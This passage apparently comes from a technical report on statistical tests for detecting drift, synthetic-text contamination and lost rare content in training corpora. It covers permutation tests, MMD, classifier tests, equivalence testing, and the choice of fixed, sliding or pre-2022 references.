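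Suppose "goblin" occurs in 10 of 9,600 answers before a model's launch and in 26 of 9,600 after it, as in the earlier example. If the overseer repeatedly shuffles all 19,200 answers and divides them into two equal groups, the 36 answers that contain the word split at least as unevenly as 26 to 10 in about 1.1 percent of shuffles. The p-value is 0.011, so the overseer rejects the null hypothesis at the 5 percent level.

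Shuffling documents individually works only if they are independent. If 500 pages of a batch come from one website, shuffling scatters them over both sets. The shuffled sets are then more alike than two ordinary batches would be, which causes false alarms. The overseer should instead shuffle each website's pages as one block.

### Testing one feature at a time

The oldest tests reduce each document to one number, such as its length. For each possible value, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the share of documents at or below it in the batch with the share in the reference corpus. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two shares. If 40 percent of the reference documents and 46 percent of the batch have at most 300 words, and no other length gives a larger gap, the statistic is 0.06. With n documents in each set, a gap is significant at the 5 percent level if it exceeds about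 1.36 × √(2/n), so a gap of 0.06 becomes significant at just over 1,000 documents per set.

*You've Changed* (2025) applies this test to psycholinguistic features of generated text to tell language models apart. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) measures how often the test detects a small difference between two classes of output in the entropy of models' next-token predictions. The median gap was 0.100 over 80 combinations of model and dataset. With samples of 50 to 10,000 tokens from each class, 65 percent of the tests were significant, and for some combinations even 10,000 tokens were not enough to detect the difference reliably.

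An overseer usually wants to test several features. When nothing has changed, testing twenty independent features at the 5 percent level gives a 64 percent chance of at least one false alarm. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the permitted false alarm rate by the number of tests, so each of the twenty tests uses a 0.25 percent level. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5 percent, whether or not the features are related.

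The correction makes it possible to search for a word that nobody has thought of. If a program tests 50,000 candidate words, the threshold for each word has to be one in a million, which changes the 1.96 in the earlier sample-size formula to 4.89. Detecting the rise from 1 to 2.75 per 1,000 answers then takes about 40,000 answers from each period instead of about 9,600. Testing a million candidate words and phrases would take about 48,000. The required sample grows slowly because the probability of a large chance difference falls very steeply with its size. Under the assumed starting rate, OpenAI could have found "goblin" in a small part of a day's ChatGPT answers without relying on a researcher to notice it. The same search would also have returned every other word whose frequency differed between the two models, perhaps thousands of them, and somebody would have had to decide which mattered.

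The Bonferroni correction is stricter than necessary when features overlap, as "goblin" and "goblins" do. An overseer can instead shuffle the labels many times, record the largest statistic among all the words in each shuffle, and use the value that only 5 percent of these maxima exceed as the threshold. This threshold accounts for the overlap and avoids the millions of shuffles per word needed to estimate a p-value of one in a million.

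### Maximum mean discrepancy

A change can also lie in how features combine, with no single feature shifting much. *Maximum mean discrepancy*, or MMD, compares complete embeddings. It requires a *kernel*, a function k(x, y) that measures how similar two documents are. A common choice is k(x, y) = exp(−d²/σ), where d is the distance between their embeddings and σ controls how quickly similarity falls with distance. The statistic is

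MMD² = average k within the batch + average k within the reference − 2 × average k between batch and reference.

The two within-set averages leave out each document's similarity to itself. If both sets come from the same distribution, all three averages have the same expected value, so the result is close to zero.

Suppose the reference corpus contains two texts, one on pruning roses with embedding (0.9, 0.1) and one on trimming hedges with embedding (0.8, 0.2). The batch contains a text on mowing lawns, (0.7, 0.3), and a guide to tax returns, (0.1, 0.9). With σ = 1, the similarity is 0.98 between the two reference texts and 0.49 between the two batch texts. The four similarities between reference and batch texts are 0.92, 0.28, 0.98 and 0.38, which average 0.64. So MMD² = 0.98 + 0.49 − 2 × 0.64 = 0.19.

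There are only three ways to divide these four documents into two pairs. The other two give −0.12 and −0.06, so the actual division has the largest value, but a random division would match it a third of the time. The p-value is therefore 1/3, and four documents are too few to support any conclusion. With ten documents on each side, there are 184,756 ways to choose which ten form the batch.

Small changes are hard to detect with MMD. If other material replaces a share ε of a batch, the true MMD² is ε² times what it would be if that material replaced the whole batch. Replacing 5 percent of the documents gives 1/400 of the value for complete replacement. Chance variation in the statistic shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of documents, so the overseer needs about four times as many documents to detect a share half as large.

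MMD is also slow on large sets. Two sets of 10,000 documents contain about 200 million pairs, and the test has to add up their similarities again after each shuffle. Shekhar, Kim and Ramdas (2022), in *A Permutation-free Kernel Two-Sample Test*, avoid the shuffles by splitting the sample and rescaling the statistic so that it follows a known distribution. They report a large gain in speed with a slight loss of power.

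### Training a classifier to tell two sets apart

Lopez-Paz and Oquab propose a classifier test that requires no kernel. The overseer labels reference documents 0 and batch documents 1, mixes them, and trains a classifier on part of the mixture to predict the label. The test statistic is the classifier's accuracy on the rest. If the two sets are the same size and come from the same distribution, the documents don't help predict the labels, so the expected accuracy is 50 percent, with a standard deviation of 1/(2√n) for n held-out documents.

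Their power formula, with a 5 percent false-alarm rate and an 80 percent chance of detection, gives the number of held-out documents that each true accuracy requires:

| True accuracy of the classifier | Held-out documents needed |
|---|---|
| 55% | 620 |
| 52% | 3,900 |
| 51% | 15,500 |
| 50.5% | 62,000 |

The overseer also needs documents to train the classifier. A more flexible classifier can detect subtler differences but needs more training documents, which leaves fewer for the test.

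Accuracy is a poor statistic for detecting a rare new kind of document, although it is easy to interpret. Suppose that 1 percent of a batch belongs to a kind absent from the reference, and the rest is unchanged. Even a perfect classifier can only guess on the other 99 percent, so its accuracy is at most 50.5 percent, and distinguishing that from chance takes 62,000 documents. Yet a random sample of 300 from the batch would contain at least one document of the new kind 95 percent of the time. To help find it, the overseer can first read the documents that the classifier assigns to the batch with most confidence, since these are the least like the reference.

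### Which test detects most

In the best-known comparison, *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) used only images. They altered part of the data in two standard collections, one of handwritten digits and one of small photographs, by adding noise, rotating or shifting pictures, making changes designed to fool a classifier, or removing some of the images in one class. They varied the strength of the change and the share of images affected, ran each test at the 5 percent significance level on 10 to 10,000 images, and repeated this on five random splits.

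The table gives the share of altered sets that three of the methods detected.

| Method | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests, with Bonferroni correction, on an image classifier's output probabilities | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| MMD on features from an untrained neural network | 43% | 61% | not run |
| Classifier trained to separate the two sets | 21% | 51% | 67% |

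Rabanser and colleagues were surprised that separate tests on single features did as well as MMD, despite the heavy correction for multiple testing. The size of the change mattered more than the choice of test. With 100 images, the best single-feature method detected 82 percent of large changes and 14 percent of small ones. Even with 10,000 images, it detected only 54 percent of small changes. Removing images from one class, the change most like tail loss, was among the hardest to detect. It was detected 7 percent of the time with 100 images and 70 percent with 10,000. The researchers left text to later work.

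Xu, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Two-Sample Test of Text Generation Similarity*, ran such a comparison on news articles about world affairs, sports, business, and science and technology. Their test trains a small language model on some of the articles, then compares the average log probability per word it assigns to the remaining articles in each set. They repeat the random split ten times and combine the p-values with either the Cauchy method or a more conservative one. They compared their test with MMD on word counts, a test on the topic shares that a topic model assigns to each article, and a trained classifier.

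The team measured false alarms by comparing two random samples from the same category, and detection by comparing different categories. The ranges below cover all categories or pairs of categories.

| Test | False alarms, 100 articles per set | Detection, 100 per set | False alarms, 500 per set | Detection, 500 per set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log probability, Cauchy method | 6–7% | 90–100% | 8–10% | 100% |
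| Log probability, cautious method | 2–3% | 80–99% | 3–5% | 100% |
| Topic shares | 4–6% | 17–41% | 4% | 81–100% |
| MMD | 4–5% | 25–71% | 0% | 45–78% |
| Trained classifier | 6–7% | 10–23% | 5–7% | 74–92% |

The log-probability test clearly detected the most, although with the Cauchy method its false alarm rate at 500 articles was up to twice the intended rate. MMD never gave a false alarm at that size, so its threshold was probably too strict, and a better-calibrated version should have detected more. The differences between topics were also very large. If the tests sometimes can't distinguish 100 sports articles from 100 business articles, they would need far more articles to detect a shift of a few percent in a mixed corpus.

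*ASK-NN* (Zakharov, Oblovatny and Zaytsev, 2026) introduces a test that counts how many reference documents have another reference document as their nearest neighbour in the pooled set, and compares it with several other tests. If two equally large sets come from the same distribution, this should be true of about half the reference documents. Most of the tests could reliably tell embeddings of human-written scientific abstracts from those of abstracts by GPT-4 at moderate sample sizes. On real embeddings, shuffling the set labels to choose the new test's threshold kept the false-alarm rate near 5 percent, but the paper's formula for the threshold did not always do so.

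On artificial data with 250 points in each set, MMD and a classical test of averages were best when the average moved, and the new test was best when the second set was more spread out than the reference. Zakharov and colleagues did not test a narrower second set, which is what tail loss would produce. In a high-dimensional space, a reference point's nearest neighbour would often lie in the narrower batch, which would lower the count. The test raises an alarm only when the count is high, so an overseer who uses it should also run it with the two sets swapped.

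Some published comparisons of drift tests lack a sound baseline. *Detecting covariate drift in text data using document embeddings and dimensionality reduction* (2023) reports that MMD signalled drift on one set of features when there was supposed to be none, and concludes that the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test performs surprisingly well. But without drift, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test's average p-value was 0.05 on the same features and 0.08 on another set. When two samples come from the same distribution, p-values from a well-calibrated test average about 0.5. Either the samples already differed or the tests were badly calibrated, so the reported detections are weak evidence about either method.

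An overseer can avoid this problem by first randomly splitting the reference corpus into two sets many times and running the complete procedure on each pair. If far more than 5 percent of the pairs produce an alarm, the procedure is faulty. This check covers only a single comparison, so an overseer who tests every new batch also has to allow for the many chances of a false alarm over time.

### What the representation leaves out

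These tests all use a representation of the documents, such as word counts, embeddings or log probabilities. They can't detect a change that leaves the representation the same, however large the sample. Rabanser and colleagues point out that it is possible to construct such a change, because different inputs can map to the same representation. They think it is unlikely to occur unless someone makes it deliberately.

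With a linear kernel, maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is the distance between the average embeddings of the batch and the reference corpus, the measure that Thomas and colleagues applied to web corpora. This measure can miss slow drift. If a batch loses equal numbers of very technical and very simple documents, which lie on opposite sides of the average, the average stays where it was even though the batch has lost both extremes. A Gaussian kernel can in principle detect any difference between two distributions of embeddings, given enough documents, but it can't recover information that the embeddings discarded. If an embedding model gives nearly the same numbers to an article for a policy and one against it, a shift from one side to the other will barely change the MMD.

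The test by Xu and colleagues misses a narrower range of changes. Its null hypothesis is only that the two averages are equal, so replacing one subject with another that is just as predictable would leave the statistic unchanged.

*Model Equality Testing* (2024), which applies MMD to the outputs of language models, describes the same trade-off for kernels. A coarse kernel may give an MMD of zero for two different distributions. A kernel that counts only exact matches can distinguish any two distributions of texts, but it has little power in a small sample because almost no two long texts match exactly. As a compromise, the paper uses a kernel that compares the characters of two texts position by position. *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests* (2020) instead trains the kernel to maximise the chance of detecting a difference.

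An overseer of training data needs several representations, chosen for the changes that would matter. Embeddings are suited to detecting changes of subject, a judge model's labels to changes of opinion, and word counts to changes in verbal habits. Testing four representations with a Bonferroni correction requires only about 42 percent more documents than testing one, because 2.50 replaces 1.96 in the sample-size formula.

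### Significant differences that do not matter

When samples are large, a significance test can detect differences too small to matter. With 10 million documents in each set, a kind of document whose share rises from 1 percent to 1.0125 percent has an 80 percent chance of producing a significant result. No two real batches match that closely, so a manager who investigated every significant difference would have to investigate every batch.

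Rabanser and colleagues ran into this problem in the digit collection. They found that the test images of the digit 6 differed from the training images (p = 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰), although researchers generally treat the creators' training and test sets as coming from the same distribution. The training sixes leaned slightly further to the right, a difference that is nearly invisible to the eye and, by the team's own check, harmless to a classifier.

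Web corpora change much more than that. Thomas and colleagues found that the average embedding within one corpus moved over the years by about as much as the distance between the 2013 documents of two separate corpora, DCLM and Nemotron. The spacing between neighbouring documents changed by less than 10 percent of that movement, so the text had mostly shifted to other subjects or styles and had not become denser. A two-sample test on two years far apart in the same corpus would almost always be significant, but the p-value would not show whether the change was a problem.

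The remedy is to decide in advance how large a change matters and test against that margin. *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (Liu and Gandy, 2026) distinguishes two ways to do this. Let D be the true distance between the batch and the reference, and θ the margin. In a *robust test*, the null hypothesis is D ≤ θ, so an alarm is evidence that the change exceeds the margin. In an *equivalence test*, the null hypothesis is D ≥ θ, so rejecting it is evidence that the batch is close enough to the reference.

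Suppose that rare subjects make up 10 percent of the reference corpus, and the overseer will tolerate a share between 9 and 11 percent in the new batch. In a sample from that batch, the share is 9.6 percent. If the sample holds 100,000 documents, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 9.4 to 9.8 percent. An ordinary test would flag the batch because the interval excludes 10 percent, but the batch passes an equivalence test because the whole interval is within the tolerated range. If the sample holds only 500 documents, the interval runs from 7.0 to 12.2 percent. An ordinary test would then detect no difference, but the batch would not pass the equivalence test, because the true share could easily be below 9 percent.

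Suppliers therefore have a reason to submit large samples for an equivalence test, while an ordinary test gives a careless supplier a reason to submit a small one. A laboratory that wants evidence before adding new data to its corpus should use an equivalence test. A robust test is better for monitoring data already in use, where someone has to investigate each alarm.

Choosing the margin is harder. For a share of documents, the margin can be based on experiments that measure how much a model's behaviour changes as that share changes. In Liu, Xu and colleagues' experiments on survey answers, a ten-point shift in the corpus moved one fine-tuned model by more than twenty points, so a ten-point margin would have been far too loose. MMD has no natural unit, and Liu and Gandy suggest using the smallest margin θ that gives the test a required power. That margin depends on what the sample can resolve,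 which may have little to do with what would harm a model.

An overseer can give MMD a meaningful scale by replacing 5 percent of the reference with material of a known kind and measuring the resulting distance. If a batch is that far from the reference, the overseer can describe it as differing by as much as replacing one document in twenty. The threshold also needs care, because Liu and Gandy found that thresholds based on a normal approximation can declare different sets equivalent too often when the margin is small. Thresholds from the *bootstrap*, which repeatedly resamples the data, controlled this error but had less power.

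### SynthSentry

The methods described so far look for any difference. *SynthSentry*, published in September 2026, targets the statistical traces of model-written text. It scores a corpus on three features:

- Lexical diversity is the number of distinct words divided by the total number of words, which tends to be lower in generated text.
- The n-gram tail measure uses the rank-frequency slope described earlier, applied to short sequences of words. Generated text should have a steeper slope.
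- The third feature is the disagreement among three small language models about how probable each document is. They usually disagree less about text that a model wrote.

The score combines these features into a *Mahalanobis distance*. Let f be the corpus's three values, μ their averages in clean reference text, and Σ the matrix of their variances and covariances there. The distance is

s = √[(f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)].

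The Mahalanobis distance measures how unusual a combination of feature values is, allowing for features that normally move together. Suppose that two features have a correlation of 0.8 in clean text, and that in a new corpus both lie two standard deviations from their clean-text averages. The distance is 2.1 if both are high, which is common for features correlated this way, and 6.3 if one is high and the other low.

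An overseer then needs a threshold for s. *SynthSentry* first fitted μ and Σ to 15 clean documents for each of six kinds of text, and set the threshold from the scores of the same 15. With a target false-positive rate of 5 percent, this naive method wrongly flagged 21.1 percent of new clean documents in three of the six domains (encyclopaedic, legal and clinical text). Tightening the target to 1 percent hardly helped. One reason is that the fitted averages lie close to the documents used to fit them, so new clean documents tend to score higher. The other is that 15 scores are too few to show what the most extreme 5 percent look like, let alone 1 percent.

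The team then kept μ and Σ but used the bootstrap to set the threshold from a separate pool of 100 clean documents. False alarms were between 4.4 and 6.7 percent in all six domains at the 5 percent target, and at most 2.2 percent at the 1 percent target. Each rate comes from 90 test documents, so 6.7 percent is six false alarms, and the true rate there could be anywhere from about 3 to 14 percent. The drop from 21 percent is still too large to be chance. For any drift score, the data that sets the threshold must be separate from the data that defines normal, and it must come in sets the same size as the ones the overseer will test, because scores vary more in small sets.

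The evidence that the score measures contamination is much weaker. The team built 36 corpora of 20 documents each by mixing a handful of clean sentences with six repetitive templates in six different proportions. The rank correlation with the share of templates was 0.969 for lexical diversity alone, 0.952 for a plain average of the three features, and 0.930 for the Mahalanobis distance.

The team explains that repetitive templates directly reduce vocabulary, which favours the diversity measure, and that fluent generated text might not reduce it. The team's test on text from real models was small, with 12 clean and 12 generated documents for each of four models. Depending on the model, the score ranked a generated document above a clean one 81 to 97 percent of the time. Five of the six "clean" domains were also template text, not real contracts or clinical notes. For now, an overseer has better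 reason to adopt the calibration procedure than the combined score.

### Sigma

Gu, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *SIGMA*, measure how much of the embedding space a set of texts occupies. They place the embeddings side by side as the columns of a matrix M and compute the *Gram matrix* G = MMᵀ. Each eigenvalue λⱼ of G measures how far the texts extend in one direction of the space. The main statistic, after a correction for sample size, is the log-determinant:

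log |G| = Σ log λⱼ.

If the texts stop varying in some direction, that direction's eigenvalue approaches zero and its logarithm falls steeply. Halving any eigenvalue, large or small, lowers the sum of the logarithms by 0.69. The statistic is therefore more sensitive to the loss of minor kinds of variation than the average distance between texts, which depends mostly on the directions with the largest eigenvalues. The error of the estimate depends on the number of texts sampled and hardly at all on the size of the corpus.

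Gu and colleagues tested the method on OPT-125m, a small model Shumailov and colleagues had also used. They trained it for 50 generations on its own continuations of 1,000 passages of technical documentation, without adding real data. After each generation, the model answered the same set of prompts, and a fixed embedding model converted the answers into 384-dimensional vectors.

The log-determinant ended 151 below its starting value when every generation started again from the original model, and 1,537 below it when each generation continued from the previous one. With 384 dimensions, this means the geometric mean of the eigenvalues fell to about 67 percent of its original value in the first run and about 2 percent in the second.

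The statistic also fluctuated in both runs. With restarts, it had fallen by 139 after five generations, then moved between −108 and −181 with no steady trend. In the other run, it rose from −1,323 to −305 in one generation and fell back to −1,285 in the next. Gu and colleagues give no alarm threshold or false-alarm rate, so a data team could not tell from their results whether a fall of 50 should cause concern. Their second statistic, a cautious upper bound, ended only 2.4 below its starting value in the run that collapsed, and was hundreds of points above that value for many generations.

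A much simpler measure also showed the loss of variety. The number of distinct word pairs divided by the total number of word pairs fell from 0.73 to 0.33 with restarts and from 0.72 to 0.25 without. As with *SynthSentry*, the more elaborate statistic has not yet been shown to detect anything that a count of words would miss. Its advantage would be clearest for text that keeps a wide vocabulary while covering fewer ideas, but neither study measured false alarms and detection on real training batches of that kind.

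## Choosing the reference and allowing for legitimate change

A two-sample test finds only differences from its reference, so the reference determines which kinds of drift an overseer can detect. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023), a survey of monitoring methods, describes three common types. A *fixed* reference stays the same until someone resets it. A *growing* reference adds each new batch to its existing data. A *sliding* reference keeps a constant size by dropping its oldest data as new data arrives. The shortest sliding reference is just the previous batch.

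### Why a moving reference hides slow drift

Suppose that the average of some feature, such as a judge model's score for political lean, moves by d with every batch. The average of batch t is then μ(t) = μ(0) + dt. If the overseer compares each batch with the one L batches earlier, the visible gap is

μ(t) − μ(t − L) = dt − d(t − L) = Ld.

The batch number t cancels out, so the gap stops growing after the first L batches. If d is 0.02 standard deviations and L is 10, the gap reaches 0.2 standard deviations at batch 10 and is still 0.2 at batch 100, even though the corpus has moved 2 standard deviations by then. A reference that averages the last W batches behaves like a single batch (W + 1)/2 steps back, because that is the average age of the batches in it.

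The table compares five references for the same drift. The last column uses the usual 5 percent false-alarm rate and an 80 percent chance of detection.

| Reference | Gap at batch 100 | Gap at batch 120, if the drift stops at batch 100 | Documents needed from each set at batch 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First batch (fixed) | 2.00 | 2.00 | fewer than 10 |
| All earlier batches (growing) | 1.01 | 0.84 | 18 |
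| Batch ten steps earlier | 0.20 | 0 | 390 |
| Average of the last ten batches | 0.11 | 0 | 1,300 |
| Previous batch | 0.02 | 0 | 39,000 |

Drift can still be detected against a sliding reference, since 390 documents are enough to find a gap of 0.2. But the gap is the same at batch 100 as at batch 10, so an overseer who tolerates differences of up to 0.25 would pass every batch. When the drift stops, the gap closes within ten batches and the chart returns to normal, although the corpus remains 2 standard deviations from where it began. A longer window shows more of the drift but reacts later to a sudden change. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) describes the same trade-off, with small windows better at finding sudden changes but liable to miss gradual ones.

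Averaging can also hide a change completely. If a subject rises from 2 to 4 percent of a corpus during the first half of a year and falls back during the second half, both halves average 3 percent. The 2023 survey warns that a badly chosen split can hide drift this way, but cites theoretical work suggesting that this is rarely a problem in practice.

The problem is worse when the alarm limit also comes from recent data. *Comparing Aberration Detection Methods with Simulated Data* describes a method for detecting disease outbreaks, called C1, that raises an alarm when a day's count exceeds the average of the previous seven days by three standard deviations. If cases rise steadily by d a day, today's count is 4d above that average. The rise also gives the seven earlier counts a standard deviation of about 2.2d, so the limit is about 6.5d above the average. A perfectly steady rise therefore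 never triggers an alarm, however steep it is. A variant called C2 leaves out the two days before today, which widens the gap to 6d, still just below the limit.

Some monitors are designed to keep bad data out of a moving reference. *Detecting Security Threats from Logon Data* (2026) proposes excluding every flagged event from the baseline until an expert has examined it, then restoring harmless events and permanently excluding malicious ones. This keeps detected attacks out of the baseline. In slow drift, however, each new example looks normal beside the recent ones, so the monitor flags few of them and the baseline follows the drift.

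Expert review is also essential to this procedure. Suppose a team flags documents more than two standard deviations from the baseline average and leaves them out of the next baseline without ever reviewing them. For a feature that follows a bell curve, the monitor flags 4.6 percent of documents at first. Each baseline is narrower than the last, until the monitor flags about 15 percent of documents even though the source has not changed. The team would be removing the tail from the data it uses to check whether the tail is intact.

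### How human text and the web change

A fixed reference avoids these problems, but the difference between it and new data includes every legitimate change since the reference was collected. Language changes, for example, and Ren, Raghavan and Garg (2026), in *Hitting a Moving Target*, measured how this affects programs that detect machine-written text. They ran the experiment on an earlier decade because nobody can be sure which recent text people wrote unaided. They trained a detector on human-written scientific abstracts from 2010 and machine-written versions of them, then tested it on abstracts from each year up to 2020.

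The detector correctly classified 85.9 percent of human-written sentences from 2010 but only 73.4 percent of those from 2020. A widely used method for estimating the machine-written share of a set of texts made a similar error. It put the share at 2.3 percent for human-written abstracts from 2010 and 15.1 percent for those from 2020, when the true share was close to zero in both years. An overseer with a 2010 reference would have concluded that machine text was spreading through the corpus, when only human scientific writing had changed.

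The web's contents change as well. Thomas and colleagues found that the drift within one web corpus rivals the distance between separate corpora, and that this drift came partly from the crawler. In 2017, Common Crawl began to include pages within two links of the million most popular sites, and the number of distinct sites doubled in one of the three corpora they studied and tripled in the other two.

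Such changes affect how well a model works. The same team trained a separate 411-million-parameter model on each year of each corpus and tested it on the other years. Each model's error grew with the number of years between training and test data, and grew more when the training data was older. They also fine-tuned a model to classify software vulnerabilities. Using labelled examples from only the most recent year, rather than the same number from all earlier years, raised accuracy on the next year by an average of 2.63 percentage points. Holding a corpus to its 2013 proportions would prevent drift but produce a worse model.

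### Two references at once

Climatologists have the same problem, because farmers and power companies need to know what weather is normal now, while anyone measuring global warming needs a fixed baseline. In 2015, the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) decided to define normal conditions by the most recent 30-year period ending in a year that ends in 0, and it kept 1961–1990 as a standard reference for long-term change. WMO's *Updated 30-year reference period reflects changing climate* (2021) explains that people who use an old normal may base decisions such as when to plant on outdated information.

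A data team can copy this arrangement by comparing every batch with both the last ten batches and a fixed corpus. A large difference from both suggests a sudden change. If the batch is close to the recent ones but far from the fixed corpus, the change happened gradually or some time ago. If it is far from the recent ones but close to the fixed corpus, something may have returned to its earlier state, for example because an engineer repaired a faulty filter.

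This works only if the team measures the batch and both references the same way. When it replaces its embedding model or judge model, it has to rescore the fixed reference, so it must keep the documents themselves, not just their scores. At least one reference also has to stay fixed. Nesen, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *MOSS*, describe a monitor for product recommendations at a large US retailer, with separate alarms for abrupt and gradual changes. If such a monitor looked for gradual changes by comparing a 7-day average with a 30-day average, the gap would never exceed 11.5 days' worth of steady drift, because the averages' midpoints are 11.5 days apart.

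Comparing the corpus with two references shows how far it has moved and roughly how quickly, but a legitimate change in the news produces the same pattern as unwanted drift. Telling them apart requires knowing where the change came from.

### Comparing within topics and sources

The opinions expressed in a corpus can appear to shift just because more of the text comes from one source. Suppose that 60 percent of a reference corpus comes from news sites, where 30 percent of documents support some policy, and 40 percent comes from forums, where 60 percent do. Overall support is 42 percent. If the next batch is 40 percent news and 60 percent forums, overall support rises to 48 percent, even though support within each source is the same as before.

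The reverse error is more dangerous. If support also falls by six points within each source, to 24 percent in the news and 54 percent in the forums, the new overall figure is 42 percent again. A chart of the total would show no change at all. The overseer can separate the two effects with the formula

change in the total = Σ (qₖ − pₖ) rₖ + Σ qₖ (rₖ′ − rₖ),

where pₖ and qₖ are source k's shares of the reference and the batch, and rₖ and rₖ′ are the shares of its documents that support the policy in each. The first sum is the effect of the changed mix, here +6 points. The second is the change within sources, here −6 points.

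This arithmetic works for one trait and a short list of sources. *Context-Aware Drift Detection* (Cobb and Van Looveren, 2022) extends the idea to whole embeddings and to contexts that vary continuously, such as a document's probability of belonging to each of several topics. Its test is a version of maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) that gives weight mainly to pairs of documents with similar contexts. The test measures the difference between batch and reference at each of many contexts drawn from the batch, then averages the results.

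An ordinary permutation test would give the wrong p-value here, because shuffling the labels at random would also mix the contexts. Cobb and Van Looveren train a classifier to estimate e(c), the probability that a document with context c comes from the batch. In each shuffle, they label a document "batch" with probability e(c), so the shuffled sets keep the difference in topics but lose any other difference between batch and reference.

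In simulations, this test's false-alarm rate stayed close to the intended one when the mix of contexts changed, while even a slight narrowing of the mix made ordinary two-sample tests very unreliable. The researchers also tried a simpler method, dropping reference items until their mix matched that of the batch. This worked for a single simple context, but it gave too many false alarms when the program had to infer the groups from the data, because it estimated the mix imperfectly. A team that records the exact source of every document doesn't need to estimate the mix, so it can often use the simpler method.

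On photographs in six broad classes, the context-aware test detected changes better than ordinary MMD when one or two classes had changed, and equally well when three or more had. Neither experiment used text.

The test assumes that the recorded context accounts for all the permitted change, and that every context in the batch also occurs in the reference. A new supplier breaks the second assumption, because the reference contains none of its documents. If the team compares by topic instead, it has to assume that the new supplier's health articles should resemble those in the reference.

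For an overseer concerned with drift, the test's greatest weakness is that it is designed to ignore changes in the mix. If forum posts in a minority dialect fall from 2 percent of a corpus to 0.2 percent and the remaining posts are unchanged, the test should find nothing. It also ignores contexts that occur only in the reference, so it misses the complete loss of a source. Nor should it detect a political shift that comes from taking more text from one party's newspapers while each newspaper stays the same. The overseer therefore has to track each source's share as well as its content, and should not treat a change as harmless just because a changed mix explains it.

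The choice of categories matters too. Comparing only websites that appear in both years would remove the effect of Common Crawl's 2017 expansion. But sites that survive for years may be larger and more professional than those that disappear, so the comparison would reveal little about the small sites where much rare content appears.

### Logging and approving changes

A team often knows about a change in advance because it planned the change. It can record the date, the reason and the expected effect on each measure before the new batch arrives, then compare the result with the prediction. Suppose a team replaces some forum posts with textbooks and expects the share of politically neutral documents to rise from 40 to 45 percent. If the share rises to 52 percent, the team predicted five points of the increase and has to explain the other seven. Moving the reference to 52 percent because someone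 had approved the textbooks would hide those seven points.

A log only covers changes that people know about, and it's only reliable if they can predict the effects. It would miss a supplier's unannounced switch to a new language model. Approved changes can also add up to slow drift. If a team approves ten changes that each move the corpus two points in the same direction, the corpus moves 20 points, even though nobody considered a change that large. The log should therefore include a running total for each measure since the fixed reference, and whoever approves the next change should see that total.

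Any prediction of legitimate change has to come before the measurement. Otherwise, a manager can easily clear an alarm by approving the change afterward, since almost any shift in a web corpus has some plausible explanation in the news.

### Fresh human text with a known origin

New text that people demonstrably wrote themselves would show how human writing has changed without adding the habits of language models. By August 2026, an estimated quarter of web pages were machine-written, so a new web crawl cannot provide such text. Ren and colleagues report that, even after talking to prominent detection companies, they know of no solution except paying writers. That is expensive, and the buyer has to make sure the writers do not use a language model. Paid writing also differs from what people write for their own reasons, so a collection of commissioned essays would contain few product complaints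 or questions about home repairs.

Updating a baseline with fresh human text is realistic for averages but very expensive for tails. If one verified document costs $20, detecting a shift of 0.2 standard deviations in an average takes about 390 new documents, or $7,800. Detecting that a kind of document has fallen from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000 takes about 47,000, or $940,000.

Ren and colleagues also tested a method that requires no new text verified as human. They trained a detector on known machine text, which anyone can generate, and an unlabelled mixture of human and machine text from the year in question. They assumed that any text in the mixture that did not resemble the known machine text was human. The share of human sentences the detector recognised fell only slightly, from 90.2 percent in 2010 to 89.8 percent in 2020.

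The method was less good at catching machine text, and it fails if the models that wrote the text on the web differ too much from those that wrote the known examples. Ren and colleagues doubt that it will work indefinitely, partly because people who read machine text may begin to write like it. If that happens, even verified human text will no longer show what human writing would have been like without language models.

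### Text from before 2022 as a standard

The usual fixed reference is text from before language models became popular. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) describes a large example, with roughly 600 billion tokens from 14 sources, including scientific papers, Reddit, news, student essays and general web pages. Wherever possible, it includes only text written by December 2022. Few organisations could afford to collect that much verified human text today.

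The old text's main advantage as a reference for the tails is that writing on many rare subjects hardly goes out of date. A guide to Norse grammar from 2015 is still useful, so if a new corpus contains no such guide, the overseer has good reason to ask why. The old text is also large enough to contain many examples of the kinds of document that occur only once in a million, while a sample of commissioned writing would almost certainly contain none.

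However, the old shares are a poor standard. Help pages for discontinued software should become rarer, and the old crawl's coverage determined how common many small subjects appeared. A reference that ends in 2022 also contains nothing on later subjects, so the overseer would not notice if they disappeared. Old text therefore works better as a list of kinds that should still be present than as a target for how common each should be. The team can add new kinds every year without deleting any, as long as someone reads examples first to keep out machine-made nonsense.

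The case for using old text as a standard for values is weaker. In *ChronoCulture*, Saha, Khurana and colleagues (2026) compared older and newer answers to the same survey questions in 72 countries between 1985 and 2022. The answers had moved by 3 percent of the question's scale or less in only 2,607 of 10,360 pairs of surveys, about a quarter. The surveys in some pairs are decades apart, so a reference from 2022 is less outdated than these figures might suggest, but it becomes more outdated every year.

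A check on majority opinion would have missed most of this movement, because 68.2 percent of the pairs that had shifted kept the same most common answer. In Bangladesh, the share of people who called army rule "very bad" fell from 70.1 percent in 1996 to 38.9 percent in 2018, but it was still the most common answer. An overseer who compares a corpus with public opinion should compare the full distribution of answers.

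Models trained only on much older text show that an outdated reference can preserve the attitudes of its time. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) trained models on Polish text from before 1918. When prompted with a period phrase about Jews in Galicia, one of them produced a hostile stereotype common at the time. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), a model of Classical Chinese, reproduces its sources' views on gender, ethnicity and social rank. Text from 2021 is far closer to present attitudes, but a developer who treated its mix of values as correct would make a smaller mistake of the same kind.

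Old text is also an imperfect record of what people believed. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) had 240 participants interact with either a current model or one trained on text from before 1930. They caution that conversations with the older model do not establish what the population of that period thought. A web corpus does not establish what a population thinks either, because it overrepresents people who write a lot online.

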